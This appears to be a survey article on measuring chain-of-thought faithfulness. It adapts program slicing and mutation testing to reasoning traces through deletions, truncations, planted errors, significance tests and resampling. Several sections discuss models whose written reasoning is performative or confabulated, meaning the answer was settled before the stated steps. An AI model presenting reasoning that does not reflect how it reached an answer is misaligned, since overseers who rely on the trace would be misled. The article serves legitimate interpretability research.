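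However, the model could still see the question throughout. A model that can tell from the review alone that "very, very slow" is a complaint will pass both tests whichever sentences remain. In one school problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. Claude still answered $18 when either of its two steps was deleted, while a small Qwen model answered $32 when the subtraction was deleted. Claude could evidently redo the subtraction, but it may still have used the written subtraction when it first answered.

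The expanded version adds a useful baseline, the model's accuracy when it answers directly, without reasoning. If reasoning improves accuracy by more than 20 percentage points but removing single sentences rarely changes the answer, Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning "scaffolding" instead of decoration. Steps that back each other up could produce this pattern.

The high figures also need checking. At first, the software that extracted answers for the news task counted topic names mentioned only in passing. Correcting this lowered the share of removals that changed Claude's answer from 73% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy from 27% to 86%. Gemini's figures in the table resemble Claude's before the correction, so they may have a similar cause. That is less likely for the DeepSeek model, which was usually right, but it would be surprising if 84% of the sentences in a short explanation were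 indispensable. The new prompt alone might have changed the answers. For a response of n sentences, the procedure includes n removals, n single-sentence tests and three tests with the sentences shuffled, but no test that uses the same prompt with the complete response in its original order. Such a test would separate the effect of removing a sentence from the effect of asking again.

Removing many steps together is a stricter test. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores steps by their causal effect on the answer, for eleven models, and reports that models largely kept their performance without the lowest-scoring half of their steps. On mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a recent model, had almost no effect.

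### Cutting the trace short

Truncation deletes everything after a chosen point, so it leaves no gap in the middle of the text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version, in which researchers cut a trace after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model may have reached its conclusion before writing the second half.

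Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* with three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science questions. After each cut, they ended the reasoning, began a sentence for the model to complete with its final answer, and recorded the model's confidence in the first word or number of that answer. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

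Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the trace for the Gemma model they tested and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Confidence then stayed high, although the models often questioned or rechecked their answers.

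The boundary is the point where the model can answer without writing more steps, which may come before it has completed the argument. In the pen trace, the imaginary model answers 28 in 40% of rollouts after S1 and 95% after S2, so the boundary is S2. The subtraction in S4 comes after the boundary, but the model still has to do it somehow. A successful check like S5 will also look unnecessary, as it does in a slice.

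Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore had less influence, but it still had some. The test is also biased toward finding the earlier text more influential, because the model had no later steps to help it recover from changes there, but could still read the intact early steps when the changes came later.

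*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that accuracy fell more gradually, almost in a straight line, as researchers removed more of the end of the reasoning. Removing only the sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference. This gradual decline and the earlier finding could both be right. If each trace has a sudden jump but at a different place, average accuracy will fall smoothly.

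### Cuts at performative steps

Some steps read like reasoning although the model already seems to have settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in nine open-weight models. They used the models' internal activations to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each step, and compared this estimate with whether the trace had stated the answer yet. They labeled a step "confabulated" if the two disagreed and the estimate barely changed during the step. Confabulated steps made up 58% of the mismatches they detected.

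They then cut traces at these steps and at random steps in the same traces. Across 2,088 comparisons, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher after cuts at confabulated steps than after random cuts. This suggests that the model needed the confabulated steps less than the others. But a random cut can fall near the beginning, before the model has done any useful work, so part of the difference may come from how much of the trace was kept. Comparing cuts at similar positions would control for this.

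A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps with text from elsewhere, and accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing neighboring or random steps hurt accuracy more. The confabulated steps therefore seem to have mattered less than others nearby, at least for whether the final answer was correct.

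### Pruning by the change in perplexity

Deletion tests take less compute if the model doesn't have to generate any text. *LIMOPro* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) deletes one step, keeps the others and measures how much the perplexity of the correct answer rises. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for the model to predict.

```
score = log( perplexity of the answer without the step
             / perplexity of the answer with the step )
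```

For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. If a model gives the answer 28 a probability of 0.9 with S4 and 0.45 without it, the perplexities are 1.11 and 2.22, and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A negative score means the answer is easier to predict without the step.

Xiao and colleagues used the scores to shorten training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided the traces into steps and helped classify them. The procedure then removed the lowest-scoring checks, alternative solutions and corrections, but kept every step that advanced the solution. In one comparison, a model trained on the shortened traces solved 63.3% of a set of competition problems, up from 56.7% for a model trained on the originals, and wrote 15% fewer tokens. In another, the model trained on shortened traces wrote 41% fewer tokens on science questions, and accuracy rose from 60.7%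 to 61.6%.

These results show that the shorter traces made good training data, but they are weak evidence of what the original models relied on. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and a Gemini model wrote the traces, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct calculated the scores. The procedure also treats the steps that advance the solution as necessary without removing them to test this. Because later steps stay in place, the scores reflect only direct effects, so a check that prompted a correction can score near zero.

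### Misleading deletions and their controls

Deletion can mislead even in ordinary programs. Binkley and Moonen describe a word-counting program that starts by setting a variable called `inword` to 0. The slicer deleted this line with one compiler, because that memory location happened to contain a 0 already, but kept it with another. To guard against this, they ran each candidate slice in several environments and accepted a deletion only if the output was unchanged in all of them. Across 61,341 comparisons between different combinations of environments, 77% of the slices were identical.

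In a reasoning trace, the question can play the same role as the leftover 0. If someone deletes S2, the model can still find 3 and 12 in the question and multiply them. The test with an empty trace shows how often the model can reach the answer without any steps. The Amazon tests avoided this problem by using an invented family, so the models had no other source for the facts.

The model may also write the deleted step again if it can continue the trace. Searching the new text for the deleted content shows how often this happens, and resampling methods try to prevent the content from reappearing. Making the model answer immediately stops it from restoring the step in writing, but it can still do a short calculation without writing it down.

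Deleting a step leaves a gap, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Without S2, S4 starts from an unexplained 36, which might lead the model to abandon the trace and start again. One control, used in Cohen and Cohen's tests, is to restart the model with the trace unchanged. Another is to delete a nearby passage of similar length that seems irrelevant, such as the remark about the colour. If this changes the answer as often as deleting S2 does, the gap itself is probably responsible. A researcher can also test whether the model detects the edit. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) includes experiments on traces with the second half missing or an irrelevant step added.

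If the researcher restores each deleted step before deleting the next, two steps that back each other up, such as two copies of the same multiplication, will both look removable. An observation-based slicer avoids this mistake because it leaves a step out once it has been successfully deleted, so the second copy becomes necessary when the first is gone. Another method, which takes fewer tests than checking every pair, is to delete all the apparently removable steps together and look for backups only if the answer changes.

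Keeping each deletion can make the result depend on the order of the deletions. In the word-counting program, one version of the slicer was able to delete the line `words = 0` because the memory for `words` happened to contain 0 already. It then had to keep the declaration of an unused variable, `lines`, because deleting it would have moved `words` to memory that didn't contain 0. The irrelevant declaration looked necessary only because of the earlier deletion. Repeating the deletions in a different order can expose such cases, in traces as well as programs. It can also show when removing more text restores the answer, as when deleting the mistaken S4 returns the model's answer to 28.

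## Altering steps and judging whether the answer changes

Deleting a step leaves a gap in the trace. Altering it instead, for example from 3 × 12 = 36 to 3 × 12 = 46, keeps the text complete and roughly the same length, so any change in the answer is more likely to come from what the step says. This part of the method borrows from mutation testing, but researchers use the mutants to evaluate the step instead of the tests. Equivalent mutants, which change the wording but not the meaning, are therefore more dangerous here because they can lead a researcher to dismiss a step the answer depends on.

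### Causal program dependence analysis

Another technique for programs comes closer to this use. Lee, Binkley and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Program Dependence Analysis*, overwrite values in a running program to measure how strongly its parts depend on each other:

1. Run the original program on a set of test inputs, and record the values of every variable, condition and return value.
2. Run it again, but overwrite one of these items. True becomes false, and a number becomes a random number similar to those in the first runs.
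3. Mark every other item as changed or unchanged.
4. Repeat with other new values and at other places in the program.

The dependence of item j on item i is then

```
P( j changes | i forced to change )  −  P( j changes | i forced to stay the same )
```

Forcing the change matters because two values can also change together when a third one affects both.

In the pen program, the printed number has a dependence of 1 on `total` and 0 on `colour`. Dependence falls between 0 and 1 when only some changes to a value alter the output. Suppose another line prints "bulk order" if `total` is above 30, and the tool replaces 36 with each other whole number from 1 to 60. The message disappears for 30 of the 59 replacements, so its dependence on `total` is about 0.51. A slice would include `total` for both outputs without showing that the message depends on it less than the printed number does.

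Lee and colleagues tried the method on a word-counting program with 15 test inputs. The condition that checks for a new line depended only moderately on the character just read, since replacing one letter with another doesn't change the condition's result. The links that count lines appeared only when the inputs contained more than one line. The measure therefore applies to a program together with its tests, and a step's score likewise applies to one question and one set of alterations.

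They also used the measure to try to locate 92 known faults in small C programs, by looking for items that affected the output more in failing runs than in passing ones. The faulty item ranked in the top ten for 43 of the faults. With a standard method that compares only which lines ran, it ranked in the top ten for 31, or 40 if ties went to the earlier line.

For a trace, the same formula becomes

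```
P( answer differs | step altered )  −  P( answer differs | step kept )
```

The second term is zero for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but usually not for a language model. If the model gives an answer other than 28 in 40% of rollouts with S2 altered and in 5% with the original S2, the dependence is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

### Mutation operators for text

Tools that mutate code follow fixed rules, but there is no agreed set of rules for English. The experiments described below use versions of four operators: changing a number, negating a claim, swapping one thing for another, and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. A paraphrase serves as a control because it changes the wording but keeps the content. The table shows them applied to S2 (3 × 12 = 36) and S4 (36 − 8 = 28).

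| Operator | S2 becomes | Answer if the model follows it | S4 becomes | Answer if the model follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 3 × 12 = 46 | 38 | 36 − 8 = 26 | 26 |
| Negate a claim | 3 × 12 is not 36 | None in particular | 36 − 8 is not 28 | None in particular |
| Swap a referent | 8 × 12 = 96 | 88 | 36 − 3 = 33 | 33 |
| Break an inference | 3 boxes of 12, so 3 + 12 = 15 | 7 | She gives away 8, so 36 + 8 = 44 | 44 |
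| Paraphrase (control) | Three boxes of twelve make 36 | 28 | Taking 8 from 36 leaves 28 | 28 |

The expected answers help to interpret a kill. If the model answers 38 after reading 3 × 12 = 46, it almost certainly used the altered number. If it answers 27, the edit may only have confused it.

The operators also differ in how easy their changes are to detect. The equation 3 × 12 = 46 is plainly false, but 8 × 12 = 96 is correct arithmetic and only conflicts with the number of boxes. A model may correct one and follow the other, so a convincing case that a step doesn't matter requires several operators.

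A good alteration changes only the content of the step. In one example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) replaces a sentence about mitochondria with one that begins "The answer is clearly B (Golgi apparatus)". A model that then answers B may have copied the letter, so its answer is little evidence of whether it used the original sentence.

### Calling a kill when answers vary

Suppose the model reaches 28 in all ten rollouts after the original S2 and in seven of ten after the altered one. Three of the twenty rollouts missed 28, and all three came after the alteration. If the alteration made no difference, the chance of this is

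```
(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18)  ≈  0.105
```

The chance that all three would fall in either group is twice as large, about 0.21. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples. At the usual 5% threshold, the result doesn't count as a kill. With 100 rollouts on each side, 96 matches against 70 gives a p-value far below 0.001, which clearly counts as a kill.

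The number of rollouts needed on each side is approximately

```
n  =  (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

where p₁ and p₂ are the true match rates before and after the alteration. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a fall from 95% to 85%,

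```
n  =  7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01  ≈  137
```

or about 140 rollouts per side. A researcher interested only in falls could use a one-sided test, which needs about 110.

If a researcher tests 150 steps of a long trace at the 5% level and none of them matters, chance alone will produce seven or eight apparent kills. The Holm–Bonferroni correction prevents most of these. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/150, the next smallest with 0.05/149, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The first threshold is about 0.0003, and detecting the same ten-point fall at that level takes about 340 rollouts per side instead of 140. Testing all 150 steps therefore takes roughly 100,000 rollouts.

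Sequential testing can reduce the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the researcher already knows that the match rate is 95% without the alteration, and wants to tell it apart from 85%. Each rollout changes a running total:

```
match:     add log(0.85 / 0.95)  ≈  −0.11
no match:  add log(0.15 / 0.05)  ≈  +1.10

total at or above  +2.77:  the mutant dies
total at or below  −1.56:  the mutant survives
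```

The limits correspond to a 5% risk of a false kill and a 20% risk of overlooking a real one. Three misses in a row are enough for a kill and fifteen matches in a row for survival, but mixed results take longer.

### Kill rules for agents and neural networks

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines several of these ideas in a testing tool for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The mutants are changes to an agent's setup rather than to its reasoning. They include removing an instruction, misdescribing a tool, swapping the underlying model and cutting the input short. A mutant dies if any one of three conditions holds:

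- The agent's verdict changes. The verdict is "pass" if a 95% confidence interval for the success rate lies entirely above a chosen threshold, "fail" if it lies entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise.
- The success rate changes by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The distribution of outputs, or of features such as which tools the agent used, changes significantly.

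The minimum in the second condition is also useful for traces. With 10,000 rollouts per side, a fall from 95% to 94% is statistically significant, but few people would conclude from it that the answer depends on the step. The third condition can catch a change that the match rate misses, such as when an alteration makes the wrong rollouts answer 38 instead of 26.

The first condition is less reliable. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 180 of 200 runs passes, while one that succeeds in 179 is inconclusive. One more failed run could therefore make an unchanged copy of the agent count as a dead mutant.

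Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference, and leaves it out of the mutation score, which can inflate the score. If ten mutants all have real effects but a small test detects only four, using that test to identify equivalent mutants excludes the other six, and the score becomes four out of four instead of four out of ten. Treating a mutant as equivalent requires enough trials to rule out an important effect. Even with ten matches out of ten, the true match rate could be as low as about 74%. By contrast, 95 matches out of 100 with an alteration and 96 out of 100 without it are enough to rule out a ten-point fall at the usual level of confidence.

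In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%.

Researchers who mutate neural networks also have to separate the effect of a change from random variation. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, planted 4,096 faults in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One kind of fault sets part of the attention calculation to zero. They trained a clean and a faulty version of each network with the same five random seeds and compared the results seed by seed. If a fault has no effect, each version is equally likely to do better with any given seed, so the chance that the clean one does better with all five is 1/32, about 0.031. One exception would raise the p-value above 0.05, so a mutant counts as killed only if it does worse with every seed.

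By this rule, 81.7% of the mutants counted as killed in encoder networks, which mainly classify text, and 55.1% in decoder networks, which generate it. Decoder mutants that changed attention scores survived most often. Jahan and colleagues suggest that a later calculation, which turns the scores into proportions, removes part of the change, leaving an effect inside the network that is too weak to show in the network's performance.

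With so many mutants, the rule would produce about 128 kills by chance even if every fault were harmless. To estimate the actual rate of false kills, Jahan and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of clean networks that differed only in their seeds. Similarly, for a trace, one can split the rollouts from the unaltered text into two groups and check how often the test finds a difference between them.

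### Planted mistakes in early reasoning traces

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 study led by Tamera Lanham at Anthropic, is an early example of this kind of experiment. The team tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of each trace to contain a mistake. The first model then regenerated the rest of the trace and chose an answer, so the experiment measured total effects.

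In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, the model used the altered number and calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead.

The table shows some of the results. The second column is roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all positions of the mistake.

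| Questions | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model usually answered correctly without reasoning, so mistakes in the reasoning rarely changed its answers. On the logic questions, reasoning barely improved accuracy, but mistakes changed almost a third of the answers. The model may have followed its reasoning even though it barely helped. It may also have been so uncertain that writing the trace again would have changed many answers even without a mistake. Regenerating the rest of the trace after an unaltered sentence would have distinguished these explanations.

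The paraphrase test in the same study provides part of this control. A model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, but individual answers can change even when accuracy does not.

The team judged at least 80% of the planted mistakes plausible. Some of the others may not have been real mistakes. Those would be equivalent mutants, and would have made the reasoning look less important than it was. The traces averaged four sentences, much shorter than those of current reasoning models.

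### Measuring the loss of confidence

Measuring how far an alteration lowers the model's confidence in its answer takes less computation than counting changed answers, which requires many rollouts. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this measure Normalized Logit Difference Decay. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.

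```
margin  =  ( highest logit for a correct answer
             − highest logit for anything else ) / typical spread of the logits

decay   =  100 × ( original margin − margin after the alteration )
                 / absolute value of the original margin
```

Suppose the original margin is 4. If the alteration reduces it to 1, the decay is 75. If the alteration reduces it to −1, making a wrong answer the most likely, the decay is 125. A negative decay means the model became more confident in the correct answer. Dividing by the spread of the logits makes it easier to compare models whose scores are on different scales.

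Ye and colleagues altered calculations, logical claims and bracket counts in traces for three sets of 100 problems. To keep the altered steps natural, they changed a step's length by at most two tokens and rejected altered mathematics steps that raised the model's perplexity by more than half. Each test altered one step and removed everything after it. The table covers two of the problem sets. It shows the average decay and the position, excluding the first step, where an alteration had the largest effect.

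| Model | School mathematics: decay | Peak | Logic with invented words: decay | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | Step 6 of 8 | 20.6 | Step 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | Step 5 of 8 | 84.3 | Step 16 of 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | Step 6 of 8 | −52.5 | Step 11 of 16 |

Ye and colleagues call the peak the reasoning horizon. They conclude that it usually comes 70–85% of the way through the trace and that later steps contribute little. Their figures range more widely, from 63% to 100%. For two of the models, the peak on the logic problems was the last step, so no steps came after it.

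Removing the later steps also makes the scores hard to interpret. If S2 becomes 3 × 12 = 46 and S4 is removed, the model may lose confidence in 28 because of the wrong number or because it now has to do the subtraction without writing it down. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. Cutting the trace at the same place without altering the step would show how much of the decay comes from the missing text.

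Gemma's negative result on the logic problems is surprising, because it answered 99% of them correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had worked out the answers before writing its reasoning, which then interfered. The operator may also have contributed, because it could turn "every wumpus is a zumpus" into "no wumpus is a zumpus", and the answers were true or false. Adding a negative statement might push a model toward "false" however it had been using the step. Reporting the results for true and false answers separately would test this.

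### Testing steps that back each other up

Most of these tests alter one step and leave the earlier ones intact, so they can miss a step that the model uses as a backup. Zhao, Sun and colleagues say two steps have an "and" relation if the answer needs both, and an "or" relation if either is enough.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* defines a True Thinking Score, which tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps as written and once with the numbers in those steps altered. Each test cuts the trace after the step, prompts the model to answer immediately, and compares the model's confidence in its original answer when the step is intact and when it is altered. The score is the average size of the two differences.

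The pen trace shows how this works for S5, the check that 28 + 8 = 36. The confidence figures are invented.

| Earlier steps | Confidence in 28 with S5 intact | Confidence in 28 with S5 altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Numbers altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first row alone would suggest that S5 is irrelevant. The second shows that the model can recover 28 from the check when S4 is wrong. The score is (0 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.20.

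Zhao and colleagues found that most steps score very low. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved competition mathematics problems, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for another set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Calculations made up the largest share of these low-scoring steps.

Some of those steps may have mattered more than their scores suggest. In a trace of 100 steps, a model that has to answer after step 5 may have almost no chance of giving its eventual answer, whether or not step 5 is correct. Both differences are then close to zero, even if the rest of the trace builds on that step. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps had higher scores on average, a pattern this limitation would produce. A step will also score close to zero if the model is already nearly certain of its answer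 from the question alone. To separate these cases, one could report the four confidence levels alongside the score, and let the model finish the trace for a sample of early steps.

The alterations add random amounts between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a step, which sometimes produces nonsense. In one trigonometry example, they changed the exponents along with the other numbers, turning a correct check into a string of unrelated powers. The model's confidence in its answer barely changed. This shows that the model could ignore a garbled check, but it might have responded differently to a plausible check that failed.

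Zhao and colleagues deleted steps that contained no numbers instead of altering them, so scores for prose and for calculations aren't fully comparable. For everyday reasoning questions, they had GPT-5 write a subtly false version of each step.

### Why altered steps survive

An altered step can leave the answer unchanged for at least five reasons, only one of which is that the model never used the step.

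| Reason | Example from the pen trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent change | S2 becomes 12 × 3 = 36 | Check whether the new step supports a different answer |
| Backup step | The trace works out 36 twice | Alter every copy together |
| Recomputation from the question | The model multiplies 3 by 12 again | Hide the question |
| Error noticed and corrected | The model writes that 46 should be 36 | Read the continuation, or stop the reasoning straight after the error |
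| Step never used | S3 changes from blue to red | Try several operators and rule out the other reasons |

It is best to catch equivalent changes before running any rollouts. For code, some tools compile both versions with optimization and compare the results. If the machine code is identical, the mutant is certainly equivalent, although many equivalent mutants produce different code. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier Java study of language models as detectors to 1,088 pairs of C programs. It compared methods by F1 score, which accounts for both missed equivalent mutants and false reports. On average, the language models scored 19% higher than older machine-learning classifiers for Java and 7% higher for C. Fine-tuned models again did better than models that only received instructions.

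A language model could screen altered reasoning steps in the same way, but its accuracy on English would need a separate test. Training didn't always transfer even between programming languages. Shu and colleagues' most accurate type of detector did worse when they trained it on Java and C together than when they trained it on one language. For a simple calculation, a script can screen the altered step by checking whether its result has changed.

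For backup steps, the researcher has to alter all the copies at once. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which uses altered solutions to test a model that judges reasoning, includes a version that replaces the final answer with the same wrong number everywhere in the trace. In the pen trace, this would change 28 to 38 in both S4 and S5. Searching for the number will miss copies in another form, such as "two dozen and four", and steps from which the model could derive it. Altering all the earlier numbers, as Zhao and colleagues do, covers more of these but makes the trace less natural.

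*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests that help with the next two causes. The researchers planted errors in reasoning models' traces, and the models often still gave the correct final answer. To find out why, the researchers kept each error the same and changed what surrounded it. In one version they hid the question, so the model had only the faulty trace to work from. In another they ended the reasoning immediately after the error, which left no room for a written correction. They also added "Wait" after the error to encourage the model to recheck its reasoning.

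Hiding the question shows whether a model needs it to correct an altered step only if the trace doesn't contain the same information. If the altered step is 3 × 12 = 46, the model can redo the multiplication using the factors in that step. If S2 becomes 8 × 12 = 96, the model needs the number of boxes Ana bought, but that number is also in S1. The researcher would have to alter S1 as well before concluding that a return to 28 depended on the question.

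The continuation can show how a model recovered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* sorts continuations into three types. The model may bypass the error and continue with correct reasoning, correct it openly, or propagate it to the answer. In one example of propagation, the trace puts A left of B and B left of C, but the altered step puts A right of C. Gemma-2-9B then listed the order as C, A, B.

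If the model openly corrects the altered step, that shows it read the step, but not that it would have relied on the original. A bypass is more ambiguous because the model may have silently repaired the error, as in the triangle example from Barez and colleagues, or may never have used the step.

Suppose S2 is changed to 3 × 12 = 46, and the model then answers 38 in 60 of 100 rollouts and 28 in the other 40. The 60 answers of 38 show that the model can use S2. In 25 of the other 40 rollouts, the model points out the mistake, and in 15 it continues with 36 − 8 without comment. It would therefore be wrong to count the 40 answers of 28 as evidence that S2 played no part in the model's reasoning, since in at least 25 of them the model checked S2 and noticed the change.

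No test can directly establish that a model never used a step, so that conclusion depends on ruling out the other explanations. It is more convincing if different alterations all leave the answer unchanged, including when the backups are altered and the question is hidden. Repeated trials can put an upper limit on how often the step matters under those conditions. If 100 rollouts after an alteration all end at 28, the true rate of other answers is probably below 3%, though a different alteration could have a larger effect.

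### Planted errors and real errors

The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that programmers make small mistakes, so mutants made by small changes to a program should resemble real faults. Researchers who alter reasoning traces need a similar reason to think their changes resemble a model's own mistakes if they want to learn what happens when the model makes them. The resemblance matters less if they only want to know whether the model uses a particular value, since an unnatural change can still show that.

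Researchers often plant errors because they then know exactly where the errors are. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs? (2026)* explains that natural errors are hard to control in a comparison of different ways to present the same reasoning. The researchers put one error in each selected trace and checked it by hand. Some errors were wrong calculations, and others were premises that contradicted the question or an earlier step.

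A trace with natural errors is often less tidy. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a participant used a visual tool to examine a 97-step trace. The tool marked a disproportionate number of calculation steps as wrong. Some errors spread through a long chain of later steps, while others affected little else, apparently because the model had tried to correct them. In a mutation experiment, some of this trace's errors would therefore look load-bearing and others harmless.

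A planted error may also be easier for the model to catch than one of its own. A model that misreads the question as saying Ana bought four boxes may misread it again when it checks the answer. If someone else changes the 3 to a 4, the model may read the question correctly and notice the conflict. Experiments with planted errors could then overestimate how often models recover from real ones. Ye and colleagues' perplexity limit removes some of the most obvious edits, but a fluent sentence can still contain a mistake that the model would never make.

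One way to compare hand-made edits with a model's own errors is to collect its wrong answers to the same question, find the first wrong step in each, and insert that step at the matching place in a correct trace. If these steps change the answer about as often as the hand-made edits do, the edits are a reasonable substitute for real errors for that model and type of question. Resampling the step, so that the model writes the replacement itself, also avoids artificial wording.

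## Resampling a step and everything after it

When a researcher changes S2 to 3 × 12 = 46, the model has to continue from a sentence it would almost never have written, so the result may depend on how the model handles odd text. Resampling avoids this by having the model generate the step and everything after it again. Researchers call such replacements on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have produced them at that point, while hand-made edits are usually off-policy.

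A mutant shows what the model does with a particular wrong value, while resampling shows how much the outcome depended on the model writing this step instead of another it might have written in the same place. In resampling, the researcher doesn't choose the replacement, so if the model writes 3 × 12 = 36 almost every time, resampling can't show what would happen if the step gave 46 instead.

### Counterfactual importance

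In 2025, Bogdan and Macar used resampling to look for thought anchors, their term for sentences that largely determine the rest of a trace and its answer. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, using ten correct and ten incorrect traces it wrote for difficult mathematics problems. They sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence.

Earlier studies often stopped the trace before and after a sentence and made the model answer immediately. This method misses the importance of a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the sentence helps only after the model has done the calculation. Bogdan and Macar let the model finish its reasoning instead.

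They compare the answers in two groups of rollouts. One group keeps the original sentence and resamples what follows. The other resamples the sentence too, but includes only rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. The counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

```
importance = KL( answers when the new sentence differs in meaning
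                 ‖ answers when the original sentence is kept )
```

A small model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8.

Suppose the model answers 28 in 95% of rollouts that keep S2. The model then writes 100 replacements for S2. Ninety of them mean the same as the original, and the model still answers 28 in 95% of those rollouts. The other ten have a different meaning, and the model answers 28 in only six of them.

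```
with the filter:     0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.95) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.05)          ≈  0.56
without the filter:  0.915 × log(0.915 / 0.95) + 0.085 × log(0.085 / 0.05)  ≈  0.01
```

Without the filter, the 90 near-copies hide the effect, for the same reason that predictable steps have a low advantage.

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common, at 33%, followed by recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of uncertainty (14%), which include decisions to go back and reconsider. Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher average importance than calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and Macar found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

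Position in the trace may explain part of this ranking. Sentences that set up the problem come near the start and scored fairly high, while statements of the final answer come at the end and scored lowest. Comparing plans and calculations at similar points in the same traces would remove this effect.

### The number of bits in hexadecimal 66666

One problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first multiplied 5 by 4 and got 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

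The share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settled on 20. The share jumped at sentence 13, where the model suggested converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. Bogdan and Macar list five alternatives the model wrote at that point. Two led to the right answer, and both proposed a conversion, one to decimal and one "step by step". One of the other three stated the fact the model needed, that 6 is 0110 in binary, but still ended in a wrong answer.

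Bogdan and Macar found that sentence 13 was by far the most important, although it contains no result. Someone reading the trace might instead pick the conversion, which gave 419,430, a number between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ that therefore has 19 bits. The model reached 19 in sentence 41, then noticed the conflict with 20 and rechecked its arithmetic. The rollouts did not all end correctly until after sentence 73, so the answer was still open during much of the checking.

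### Attention to earlier sentences

Bogdan and Macar also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. A transformer processes earlier text through many attention heads, each of which weights the words differently. Some heads focus on the same few earlier sentences throughout the later text. Bogdan and Macar call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. These heads gave the most attention to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks.

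*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) similarly reports that many of the sentences with high attention scores in a 7-billion-parameter model were plans or reflections. The paper uses the same attention measure, so it doesn't show separately that those sentences affect answers.

To test whether the receiver heads matter, Bogdan and Macar disabled 512 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they disabled mostly other heads from the same layers. The difference was statistically significant, but disabling only 256 heads had much less effect, whichever way they were chosen.

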